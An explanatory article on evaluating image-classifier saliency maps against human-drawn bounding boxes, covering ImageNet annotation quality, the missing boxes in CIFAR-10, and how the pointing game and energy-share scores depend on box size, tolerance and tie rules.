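# Bounding boxes as ground truth for saliency maps on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

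## Saliency maps, bounding boxes and the assumption that links them

A saliency map gives each pixel in a picture a number that ranks its importance to an image classifier's output. Researchers usually display the map as a heat map laid over the picture, and some call it an attribution map. Nobody knows in advance what the right map is for a given classifier and picture, so anyone proposing a new method for computing maps needs an outside standard to check them against. A common choice is the bounding box, an upright rectangle that a person drew around an object in the picture. If the label is "goldfish" and the bright part of the map falls inside the rectangle around the goldfish, the map gets a good score.

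The check requires bounding boxes. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, has them, but CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images, does not.

### From class scores to saliency maps

An image classifier takes an image $I$ and computes a class score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$. Softmax then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing each $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes therefore outputs 1,000 numbers, none of which corresponds to a location in the image.

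Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, recovered positions by calculus. Suppose first that the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of a pixel's weight would then be its importance. The score of a deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the method keeps the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring sign:

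$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right| \text{ at } I = I_0$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $k$ indexes the colour channels. This is the input gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The map measures sensitivity near this image and does not divide the score among the pixels.

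Class activation mapping, or CAM, does make such a division, though on a coarser grid. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks of a particular shape. The last convolutional layer of such a network is a stack of small grids, each of which responds to one visual pattern. The network pools each grid into a single number and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers to get the class score. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the strength of pattern $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that pattern for class $c$. The map is

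$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

Summing $M_c$ over all positions gives the class score $S_c$ (apart from a constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero). The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. With a 14×14 grid and a 224×224-pixel input, each position corresponds to a 16×16-pixel patch, so the map cannot follow a thin outline. Grad-CAM, a widely used successor, computes the weights from gradients, so it works on more kinds of network.

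Other methods hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used many random masks instead of one moving square, then averaged the masks, weighting each by the class probability for the masked image.

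These methods can produce different maps for the same network and picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this happens because a map of $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown values and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps would fit. Extra requirements, such as that the values add up to the score, narrow the choice but do not settle it. This makes a bounding box appealing as ground truth, because the person who drew it had no saliency method in mind.

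### Boxes, masks and overlap

A bounding box consists of four numbers, two for position and two for size. ImageNet boxes must be tight, meaning each is the smallest upright rectangle that contains every visible part of the object. Even a tight box can include a lot of background, which a segmentation mask leaves out by marking the object pixel by pixel. A ball fills about 79% of its tightest box, but a pencil lying diagonally fills very little. *Restricting the Flow* (2020), which scores saliency maps against ImageNet boxes, acknowledges that the boxes may include irrelevant areas when the object is not rectangular.

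The usual measure of agreement between two regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a 10×10 pixel object and a proposed box of 20×20 pixels that contains it. The shared area is 100 pixels and the combined area is 400, so the IoU is 0.25. This falls well below the usual threshold of 0.5, even though the box covers the whole object.

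The relevant subset of ImageNet, often called ImageNet-1k, comes from a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). It has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, each with one label. Paid online workers drew and checked boxes for all the validation and test photographs and for part of the training set.

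CIFAR-10 has no bounding boxes. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. In the binary version, each image's record is 3,073 bytes long and contains only a one-byte label and 3,072 bytes of colour values (32 × 32 × 3). Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, ran experiments on both datasets but scored maps against boxes only on ImageNet, and gave the lack of boxes in CIFAR-10 as their reason. A comparable check on CIFAR-10 needs a substitute for the boxes, such as a mosaic of several images or a patch planted at a known position.

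CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, with 1,024 pixels against 50,176 in a typical 224×224 ImageNet input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports removing two convolutional layers from a standard network to keep its final feature map usable on CIFAR-10, and the map was still only 4×4. If someone drew a box around the object, it would have only 16 cells to select from in a saliency map of that resolution.

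### The argument behind the check

Why should a good map fall inside the box at all? Authors rarely spell the reasoning out, but it needs four premises.

1. The label names an object in the picture. This is a claim about the data.
2. The box contains that object. This too is about the data.
3. A classifier that gets the label right does so by using the object. This is about the classifier.
4. A correct map puts its high values on whatever the classifier used. This is about the map.

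It follows that a correct map puts its high values inside the box.

The claims about the data, which people can check by looking at the images, hold up fairly well. But Wang, Fredrikson and Datta came across many ImageNet boxes that missed relevant objects or were too big to isolate the relevant features.

The claim about the classifier is much harder to test, because the classifier's evidence is what the saliency map was supposed to reveal. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a photograph as "car" partly because of the road. A map that correctly highlights the road then loses marks against the box around the car. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers added the localisation task in 2011 to evaluate whether algorithms learn the look of the object itself rather than its surroundings. Grading saliency maps against the same boxes assumes what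 that task was meant to test, namely that classifiers use the object.

Some direct evidence supports the premise. Zeiler and Fergus tested this with their grey square, and in the three photographs they show, the probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the object. These examples show that a network can use the object, but not that it always does or that it uses nothing else.

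Even where the premise is true, a classifier that uses the object may not use all of it. The CAM maps that Zhou and colleagues show for the classes briard (a breed of dog) and hen highlight the animal's head, and those for barbell highlight the plates. Simonyan and colleagues expected gradient maps to highlight only part of the object too, so when they wanted to outline whole objects, they used colour to spread the highlighted region over the rest. The four premises therefore support scoring a map on whether it stays inside the box. Scoring it on whether it also fills the box requires a further premise, that the classifier uses the whole object, and the briard is a counterexample.

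If all the premises about the data and classifier hold, a correct map lies in the box, so a map outside the box is wrong. But these premises do not also imply that a map inside the box is correct, which is what anyone who uses boxes to grade maps wants to conclude.

A saliency map can easily highlight the area inside the box for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several saliency methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any network. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods. On a photograph whose sharpest edges belong to the labelled object, its output would match the box well but contain no information about the classifier.

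Wang, Fredrikson and Datta are unusually open about assuming that the features inside a box are more relevant to the image's label. That is reasonable for the label, but a saliency map is meant to show which features matter to the network's output. The label and the output both depend on the object only if the premise about the classifier is true.

### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

The box check is meant to measure faithfulness. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, define a faithful explanation as one that picks out all the image regions with a substantial influence on the model's output, and no others. Localisation is the agreement between the map and a region that people marked, so its definition does not refer to the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a similar distinction in research on language models,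 between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A heat map centred on the goldfish is plausible in this sense, whether or not it is faithful.

Two tests are meant to measure faithfulness without bounding boxes. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues described alongside their masking method, removes pixels from the map's highest-ranked to its lowest and records how the class probability changes. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model relies on, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small.

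The weight-randomisation test, from Adebayo and colleagues, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map barely changes, it depends little on what the network learned.

Some popular methods failed the randomisation test. Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave essentially the same map however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The test can only rule methods out, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank the pixels incorrectly.

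The deletion test goes further, since it scores individual rankings. But removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and a photograph full of black patches looks unlike the training data. The probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the image now looks unusual, so a deletion score is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the pixels. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters on a breast MRI classifier. With black patches, a random ranking got an area of 0.355 and the saliency methods got between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely separated them from chance. When the researchers instead left the patches out of the network's computation, the random ranking got 0.512 and the two best methods got 0.336.

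*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) measures both localisation and faithfulness in a network trained to distinguish three types of brain tumour, with and without an extra training term that makes Grad-CAM maps more consistent when the image is cropped or flipped. The extra term raised the share of images whose brightest map pixel lay inside the radiologists' tumour outline from 27.24% to 36.02%. The area in the deletion test worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. The reverse test, which restores pixels instead of removing them, improved from 0.73 to 0.78, and a third test stayed at 0.57. The changes in the deletion and restoration tests are no bigger than the variation between the five splits of the data, which suggests that localisation rose and faithfulness did not measurably change.

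That experiment compares two different networks. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, which keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the map. Its method, PACE, multiplies in a second signal that the classifier never received and that responds to anything anomalous in the image. The paper measures faithfulness against an occlusion map, made by covering each cell of a 16×16 grid in turn and recording the change in the class score. PACE matched radiologists' boxes better than the comparison maps did at loose overlap thresholds, but no better at strict ones. It matched the occlusion map less well than they did, on all three network architectures and in every training run. The paper therefore presents PACE as a tool for finding abnormalities and recommends the class activation map for explaining the classifier's prediction.

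## What the ImageNet boxes record and which images are scored

The box check relies on two assumptions about the data. How well they hold depends on how people labelled and boxed the ImageNet photographs and on which photographs a researcher scores.

### How workers labelled and boxed the photographs

The organisers collected the class labels before the boxes. They entered the name of each class and its synonyms into image search engines, then showed the results to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a definition of the class and marked the photographs that contained it. Russakovsky and colleagues collected several votes on each photograph, with more votes for easily confused classes, such as Burmese cats, than for broad ones, such as cats. The workers only confirmed or rejected one label, and were not asked what else was in the picture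 or whether another of the 1,000 classes would fit it better.

For the boxes, the organisers split the work into three small tasks for three different people:

1. One worker draws one box around one instance of the labelled object.
2. A second worker checks that the box is correct.
3. A third worker checks that every instance has a box.

Drawing a box takes much longer than answering a multiple-choice question, so it was cheaper to have one person draw and two people check than to have several people draw the same box and compare the results. The organisers also mixed in images with known answers to catch careless checkers.

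The organisers limited boxes to the visible parts of an object because annotators would disagree about where the hidden parts were. A box still includes anything between the visible parts, such as the bars of a cage in front of a bird.

The 2012 version of ImageNet, which researchers still use, has 593,173 boxes on 523,966 training images, about 41% of the training set. The validation images have 64,058 boxes. The organisers keep the boxes for the test images private, so researchers usually score saliency maps on the validation set.

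The boxes are good. Russakovsky and colleagues report a check of 200 images from each of ten categories, including bear, bottle and bookshelf. In 97.9% of the images every instance had a box, and 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. The remaining 0.8% all had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box. The ten categories are broader than many of the challenge's classes, which include 120 breeds of dog, but a worker can draw a tight box around a dog without knowing its breed.

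The main limitation is that the boxes mark only one class per image. One validation photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes, but only the mouse has a box. The rules for the 2012 challenge allowed five guesses per image so that an algorithm would not lose marks for naming an object that was present but unlabelled (ImageNet, 2012). Saliency scoring has no such allowance, since it compares the map for one class with the boxes for one class.

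The same rules accept a predicted box that overlaps any instance of the labelled object. This also makes sense for saliency maps, because a classifier may need only one goldfish to recognise a photograph of several. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) uses a similar rule for one of its scores, which is the best result from comparing the map with each box.

### From the photograph to the classifier's input

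ImageNet photographs come in many sizes and shapes, but the usual classifiers take a 224×224-pixel square. Before comparing a box with a saliency map, researchers have to transform the box in the same way as the photograph. Żołna and colleagues describe two common ways of doing this and note that papers differ in which they use.

The first is to shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then cut out the central square. This preserves the shapes of objects but discards the edges of the photograph. If a photograph is 500 pixels wide and 375 high, the central square covers 375 of the 500 columns, so the crop removes the outer 62.5 columns on each side. If an object's box runs from the left edge to column 100, only 37.5% of it is inside the square. A box derived from the saliency map cannot extend beyond the square, so its IoU with the full box is at most 0.375, which is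 below the usual threshold of 0.5 however good the map is.

Trimming the true box to the visible part can avoid this, but cropping also affects the scores for objects that it leaves whole. A centred box of 200×200 pixels covers 21% of the full photograph and 28% of the central square. A map with the same value everywhere would have 21% of its total inside the box before cropping and 28% after, although it contains no more information.

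The second way is to squeeze the whole photograph into the square. This cuts nothing off, and the IoU of two boxes stays the same because squeezing multiplies every area by the same factor. But it distorts shapes, so the map explains the classifier's response to an altered picture. In the 500×375 example, a ball becomes an ellipse three quarters as wide as it is high.

Żołna and colleagues compared the two ways of resizing using their own method, which trains a network to highlight everything that any classifier could use. The localisation error, which is the share of images on which a box derived from the map overlaps the true box too little, differed by 0.6 percentage points. They do not report which way was better, and the difference could be larger or smaller for other methods.

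They call this 0.6-point difference small, and for most purposes it is, but it equals their method's lead over the best earlier method in their comparison that learned without boxes (36.1% error against 36.7%). Resizing also mattered more than the randomness of training, since ten training runs of their method ranged only from 36.0% to 36.3%. A 0.6-point lead between two papers therefore means little unless both resized their images in the same way.

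### Which images researchers keep

Many ImageNet photographs are close-ups. According to ImageNet's own analysis of the 2012 data, the average box covers 35.8% of its image. Boxes around basketballs and ping-pong balls average about 2%, while those around T-shirts, spiderwebs and manhole covers average more than half. If the object fills most of the picture, almost any map will fall inside the box, so researchers often leave such images out, though their cutoffs vary.

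*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method related to Grad-CAM that works without gradients. The table compares the paper's selection of images with two others.

| Paper | Limit on object or box size | Other conditions | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score-CAM* | No more than 50% of the image | Only one box for the labelled class | 500, chosen at random |
| *Restricting the Flow* | Less than 33% of the image | None stated | 11,849 |
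| Wang, Fredrikson and Datta | Less than 80% of the image | Correctly classified; from ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet classes | 1,500 |

The limit of 33% removes more than three quarters of the validation set. The limit of 80% removes only extreme close-ups.

Scores from these three sets of images are not comparable, and the main reason is box size. Suppose a box covers a fraction $a$ of the image, and the map's average value inside the box is $r$ times its average value outside. The fraction of the map's total that lies inside the box, the energy share, is then

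$$\text{share} = \frac{r a}{r a + (1 - a)}$$

A uniform map has $r = 1$ and a share of $a$, which is the chance level. A map that is twice as strong inside the box as outside has $r = 2$. Its share is 33% if the box covers 20% of the image, 62% if it covers 45%, and 82% if it covers 70%, although $r$ is the same in all three cases. A paper that includes images with large boxes will therefore report higher shares than one that excludes them, even for the same method and classifier.

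Wang, Fredrikson and Datta keep only images that the classifier gets right, which suits the box check because the argument for it assumes a correct prediction. When a classifier mistakes a dog for a cushion, there is less reason to expect the map for "cushion" to lie on the dog. *Score-CAM* requires a single box per image, which changes the mix of classes. Photographs of strawberries have 5.4 boxes on average and photographs of pretzels 5.1, so its selection must contain few of either.

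Averages over fewer images are noisier. Each image's energy share lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average can be as high as 2.2 percentage points over 500 images, but is at most half a percentage point over 11,849.

Comparisons within one paper are fairer because every method is scored on the same images, but the choice of images can still favour one kind of map. A ping-pong ball that covers 2% of a 224×224 input is about 32 pixels across, or two cells of a 14×14 class activation map. A map that coarse will spill over the edges of the box even if it is centred on the ball. Pixel-level methods do not have this problem, so a selection of small objects favours them over class activation maps much more than a selection of large objects does.

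### What a new annotation of the validation set found

All these selections were made without questioning the labels or boxes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) instead re-annotated the whole validation set from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and named the result ReImageNet.

Seven annotators, trained in-house, worked on classes in related groups so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through the photographs in each class and wrote a definition that matched them, because some class names are misleading. The "tiger cat" class, for instance, contains striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. In each image, the annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. Software suggested boxes and likely classes, which they could accept, change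 or ignore. In a second pass, still under way when the paper came out, they reviewed their work with suggestions from newer AI models.

The paper's headline figures are that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of images need more than one label, and that 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. These groups overlap. The paper's counts sort the 50,000 images into four groups that do not:

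| What the new annotation found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes, and the original label is one of them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One or more classes, but not the original label | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows add up to the 12%. Only the images in the first row, a little over half of the validation set, fit the simple case of one label for one kind of object.

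Twelve per cent is far more than the organisers expected. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images themselves and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. Much of the gap probably comes from the question people had to answer. Someone shown a desert snake and asked whether it is a Saharan horned viper can easily say yes. Volkov and colleagues found such a photograph, traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and corrected the label to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost the same. The new definitions probably explain some of the gap too.

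The new figures are also inexact. The annotators were not wildlife experts and all came from European countries, and the software's suggestions may have influenced them. A mistake in a class definition affects every image of that class. The share of images with several labels also depends on how closely annotators look. Estimates from four earlier efforts, some of which covered only part of the validation set, range from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues at first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but changed the rule when they found people zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set.

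### What these defects do to a saliency score

A box can be correct even when its label is wrong. The original box around the sidewinder presumably still contains the snake, and a classifier that relies on the snake will produce a map that fits the box, whichever species it predicts. It is a bigger problem when the label is for a different kind of object. One photograph is labeled "pier", but the new annotators found a suspension bridge and a cliff. If the original box surrounds only part of the bridge, or something next to it, a correct map for "suspension bridge" may score badly.

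The 1,886 images without an ImageNet object each have a box, but there is no correct place for the saliency map to highlight in them. Keeping only correctly classified images does not reliably remove them, because "correct" means that the classifier's prediction matches the original label. The predictions of EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, match the original label on 90.73% of all 50,000 images and on 91.33% of the 48,114 that contain an ImageNet object, so they match it on about three quarters of the remaining 1,886. Some of these photographs may show things that resemble the labelled class, but the network may also have learned the dataset's mistakes.

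If each image's score lies between 0 and 1, the images without an ImageNet object can change the average over the full validation set by at most 3.8 percentage points, and all the wrong labels together by at most 12. The real effect must be much smaller, since many of the boxes still surround a sensible object, but it may differ between methods. A map that highlights whatever is conspicuous, regardless of class, can still match a box with the wrong label, while a map that responds only to evidence for the labelled class is less likely to, because that class is not in the picture. Wrong labels therefore tend to favour maps that ignore the class, even though ignoring it is a fault in a saliency method.

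Images with several classes are a more common problem. In the photograph of the computer mouse, a classifier might reasonably predict "desk". A map for that prediction would highlight the desk and miss the box around the mouse, although both the prediction and the map were right. On images with several labels, EVA-02's prediction matches the largest object 59% of the time but matches some annotated object 91% of the time. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by computing the map for the original label, or by scoring only images where the prediction agrees with that label. Neither step helps if the classifier uses the keyboard as evidence for the mouse.

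Restricting the test to small objects probably makes this problem more common. When the ImageNet organisers reused these photographs for a task that involved finding every object in a picture, they discarded images in which the labelled object covered more than half the area, because they considered such images unlikely to contain other objects of interest. The images that pass a size limit are therefore the most likely to contain objects without boxes.

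ReImageNet partly solves this problem because it also has boxes for the other classes, with 96,051 boxes in total. A researcher could keep only images with one class and a correct label, or score the map for each class against that class's boxes.

It also marks some objects as "dominant", meaning that a person notices them immediately. The annotators used their judgement rather than the object's size, and marked a small hockey puck as dominant but not a doormat that takes up most of its picture. An image can have several dominant objects or none. The mark could help choose which box a map should match, but only 668 of the 16,666 images with several labels have a dominant object. What a person notices first also may not be what the classifier uses. EVA-02's prediction matched a dominant object on 77% of those 668 images.

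Switching to the new boxes is likely to change the scores, because the annotators left what the paper describes as a moderate margin around objects. If the margin is 10% of the object's width and height on each side, the new box has 1.44 times the area of the tight original, and the IoU of the two is 0.69. A margin of 21% would bring the IoU below 0.5, so a tight box derived from a map would count as a miss. The energy share can only rise or stay the same, because the larger box contains everything the tight one did. ReImageNet also uses a single box for five or more instances of the same class, which includes the gaps between them. Scores on the old and new boxes are therefore no more comparable than scores from different selections of images.

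### Masks instead of boxes

Even with better labels, a rectangular box still includes background. If a pencil lies diagonally, for example, a map could highlight only the empty corners of the box and still get a perfect energy share. The same map would score zero against a segmentation mask. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that masks would be more accurate than boxes and leaves them to future work.

The original challenge data has no masks, but a later dataset, ImageNet-S, supplies them for a subset of ImageNet's photographs. Outlining an object by hand takes longer than drawing a box, so some researchers now use software. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) made masks of the object and the background in ImageNet images with GroundedSAM, which combines a detector that finds objects from a text description with a model that outlines them. They used the masks to study the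 mistakes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each mistake, they computed a saliency map for the class CLIP predicted and measured its IoU with both masks. They attributed the mistake to the object if the IoU with the object mask was higher, and otherwise to the background.

Automatic masks can also be wrong. If the software looks for an object by its label and the label is wrong, it may outline the wrong thing or find nothing. Hand-drawn masks, such as those in ImageNet-S, can be used to measure how often the automatic outlines are wrong. These errors matter more for Agarwal and colleagues than for someone who only wants an average score, because they use the mask to decide the cause of each of CLIP's mistakes. If the mask misses the animal, a saliency map centred on the animal counts as evidence that CLIP relied on the background.

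## Scoring the map directly: peak, share and ranking

The simplest rules for comparing a saliency map with a bounding box use the map's values without first turning the map into a region. Three are common: the pointing game, which depends only on the highest-valued pixel; the energy share, which depends on the sum of the values; and the top-n rule, which depends on how the pixels rank by value.

### One map under three rules

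Let $M_i$ be the map's value at pixel $i$, $B$ the set of pixels inside the box, $n$ the number of pixels in $B$, and $N$ the number in the whole image. For now, we assume that no value is negative.

- **Pointing game:** the image is a hit if the pixel with the largest $M_i$ is in $B$, and a miss otherwise. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of images.
- **Energy share:** $\sum_{i \in B} M_i \,/\, \sum_{i} M_i$, averaged over the images.
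- **Top-n rule:** $|T_n \cap B| \,/\, n$, where $T_n$ is the set of the $n$ highest pixels, again averaged over the images.

As an example, a 4×4-pixel map has a 2×2 box in the lower right corner. The pixels in the box have values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the twelve pixels outside it each have a value of 0.1. The values in the box sum to 1.8, out of 3.0 for the whole map. The table shows the scores for this map and for two versions that each have one pixel changed.

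| Map | Pointing game | Energy share | Top-n rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hit | 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.60 | 4/4 |
| One outside pixel raised from 0.1 to 3.0 | Miss | 1.8 / 5.9 ≈ 0.31 | 3/4 |
| The highest pixel in the box raised from 0.9 to 3.0 | Hit | 3.9 / 5.1 ≈ 0.76 | 4/4 |

One bright pixel outside the box turns the hit into a miss and halves the energy share, but it displaces only one box pixel from the top n. If its value were 300 instead of 3.0, the energy share would fall below 0.01, but the top-n score would still be 3/4. A single pixel cannot change the top-n score by more than $1/n$, which is tiny for a real box with thousands of pixels.

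### The pointing game

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game to test whether a map picks out the right object in a crowded scene. They gave each method the target object, so the score does not depend on whether the classifier would have predicted it. They computed the share of hits for each object category and averaged these shares across categories.

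Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC, which has boxes for 20 categories of everyday object, and 40,137 from COCO, which has segmentation masks for 80 categories. They did not use ImageNet because most of its photographs have only one labelled class. Many objects in VOC and COCO still fill so much of the picture that the test is trivial, so Zhang and colleagues also reported scores on a "difficult" subset, in which the target category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

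The table gives some of the paper's results for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, as percentages. The paper's own method, Excitation Backprop, passes the class score backwards through the network along positive weights only. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "anything but this class".

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
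| Input gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row uses no network and always points at the centre of the image. This is right on more than two thirds of the VOC images, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method, scored lower than that (68.1%) with another of the three networks tested. A pointing score of 70% therefore means little without the centre's score on the same images. The difficult subset separates the methods better, because the centre's score falls by 27 points there and the contrastive method's by 13.

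Later methods came close to the ceiling. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reached 94.2% on all the VOC images and 88.8% on the difficult ones with a newer network, ResNet-50. The paper also points out the rule's main weakness, that it ignores everything except the peak. If the 4×4 map had a single 0.9 in the box, zeros in the other three box pixels, and 0.89 everywhere outside, it would still score a hit, although only 8% of its total would be in the box.

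Zhang and colleagues widened the true region by 15 pixels on every side before checking whether the map's peak fell inside it. This tolerance makes up for the coarseness of the class activation maps. The images were 224 pixels along the shorter side and the maps only 7 cells, so each cell was 32 pixels wide and the peak's position was accurate only to within about half a cell, or 16 pixels.

The tolerance helps most with small objects. A 32×32 box covers 2% of a 224×224 image, but with 15 extra pixels on each side it becomes 62×62 and covers 7.7%. A random point is then almost four times as likely to score a hit. A 150×150 box grows only from 45% to 65% of the image.

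A fixed pixel tolerance makes no sense for much smaller images. The pointing game in MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, counts a hit if any part of the box lies less than 15 pixels from the peak, whatever the size of the image. The example in its documentation is a 32×32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, with a 10×10 box near the middle. In that image, 1,012 of 1,024 possible peak positions count as hits, so a random point succeeds 98.8% of the time. Without the tolerance, it would succeed 9.8% of the time.

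The pointing game's definition assumes a single highest pixel, but in many maps several pixels tie for the highest value. Some methods give every pixel in a patch the same value, and others produce a mask that is either on or off at each pixel. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) avoids the pointing game partly for this reason, and instead counts a hit when more than half of the mask lies inside the object.

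Anyone who does use the pointing game on such maps has to decide what to do with the tied pixels. There are at least three rules in use, and they give different answers for a completely flat map on the 4×4 example:

| Rule for ties | Where it is used | Score of a flat map |
|---|---|---|
| A hit if any of the tied pixels is in the box | Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating saliency maps | Always a hit |
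| Use the first tied pixel in reading order | MindSpore | A miss, because the first pixel is the top left corner (ignoring the tolerance) |
| Choose one of the tied pixels at random | *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* | A hit 4 times in 16 |

Only the random choice scores a flat map at chance. The first rule gives it a perfect score, even though the map contains no information. The first rule also favors blocky maps. If the highest patch is 16×16 pixels and one column of it lies inside the box, 16 of the 256 tied pixels are inside. The first rule counts this as a hit, whereas a random choice would hit about 6% of the time. The choice of rule can change which method wins. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), drawing one tied pixel at random removed most of the advantage of two patch-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP.

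*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which tests saliency methods on tissue slides and other images outside ImageNet, breaks ties at random and drops the 15-pixel tolerance. For whole slides, where the map has one value per patch, it requires the top patch to be at least half tumour. Pointing scores from different papers may therefore differ because of the tolerance or the tie rule, even if the maps are identical.

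### The energy share

*Score-CAM* introduced the energy share in 2019 as an extension of the pointing game, calling it the "energy-based pointing game". It replaces the pointing game's yes-or-no result for one pixel with a number that depends on the whole map, so a map with a well-placed peak cannot score well if most of its total saliency lies outside the box.

The chance level for the energy share is $a = n/N$, the fraction of the image that the box covers. If the tolerance is zero, the other two rules have the same chance level, because a random point lands in the box with probability $a$ and a random ranking puts, on average, a fraction $a$ of its top $n$ pixels there.

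What an energy share of 0.6 means therefore depends on the box. Solving the earlier formula for $r$, the ratio of the map's average value inside the box to its average value outside, gives, for a share $s$,

$$r = \frac{s\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-s)}$$

| Box covers | Chance level | Ratio $r$ for a share of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the image | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.0 |
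| 80% | 0.80 | 0.375 |

The 4×4 example is in the second row, with an average of 0.45 inside the box and 0.1 outside. A share of 0.6 is an excellent result when the box covers 10% of the image, but when the box covers 80%, it means the map is weaker on the object than on the background.

*Score-CAM* used VGG-16 to compare eight methods on its 500 images, each with one box of limited size. A year later, *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same rule to 2,000 random ImageNet validation images, with no stated limit on box size. The two papers share an author, and both tested three of the same methods on the same type of network.

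| Method | Energy share in *Score-CAM* | Energy share in *SS-CAM* |
|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 36.3% | – |
| Input gradient | 41.3% | – |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4% | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7% | – |
| Mask (learned by optimisation) | 56.1% | – |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 39.95% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3% | 40.16% |
| Score-CAM | 63.7% | 40.10% |

Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by almost 16 points in the first column but by only 0.15 points in the second. The best version of the new method that *SS-CAM* proposes does no better on this network, at 40.27%. The average ImageNet box covers about 36% of its image, so a flat map would score around 36%, and a share of 40% means that the map is only about 1.2 times as strong inside the box as outside.

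Box size cannot explain the difference between the columns. *Score-CAM* removed the images with large boxes, which should have lowered its scores, yet they are higher. One possible cause is the routine step of subtracting a heat map's smallest value before display, so that the map starts at zero. Subtracting 0.1 from every pixel in the 4×4 example leaves 1.4 in the box and nothing outside, so the energy share rises from 0.60 to 1.00. The peak and the ranking stay the same. An energy share is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how it rescaled the maps.

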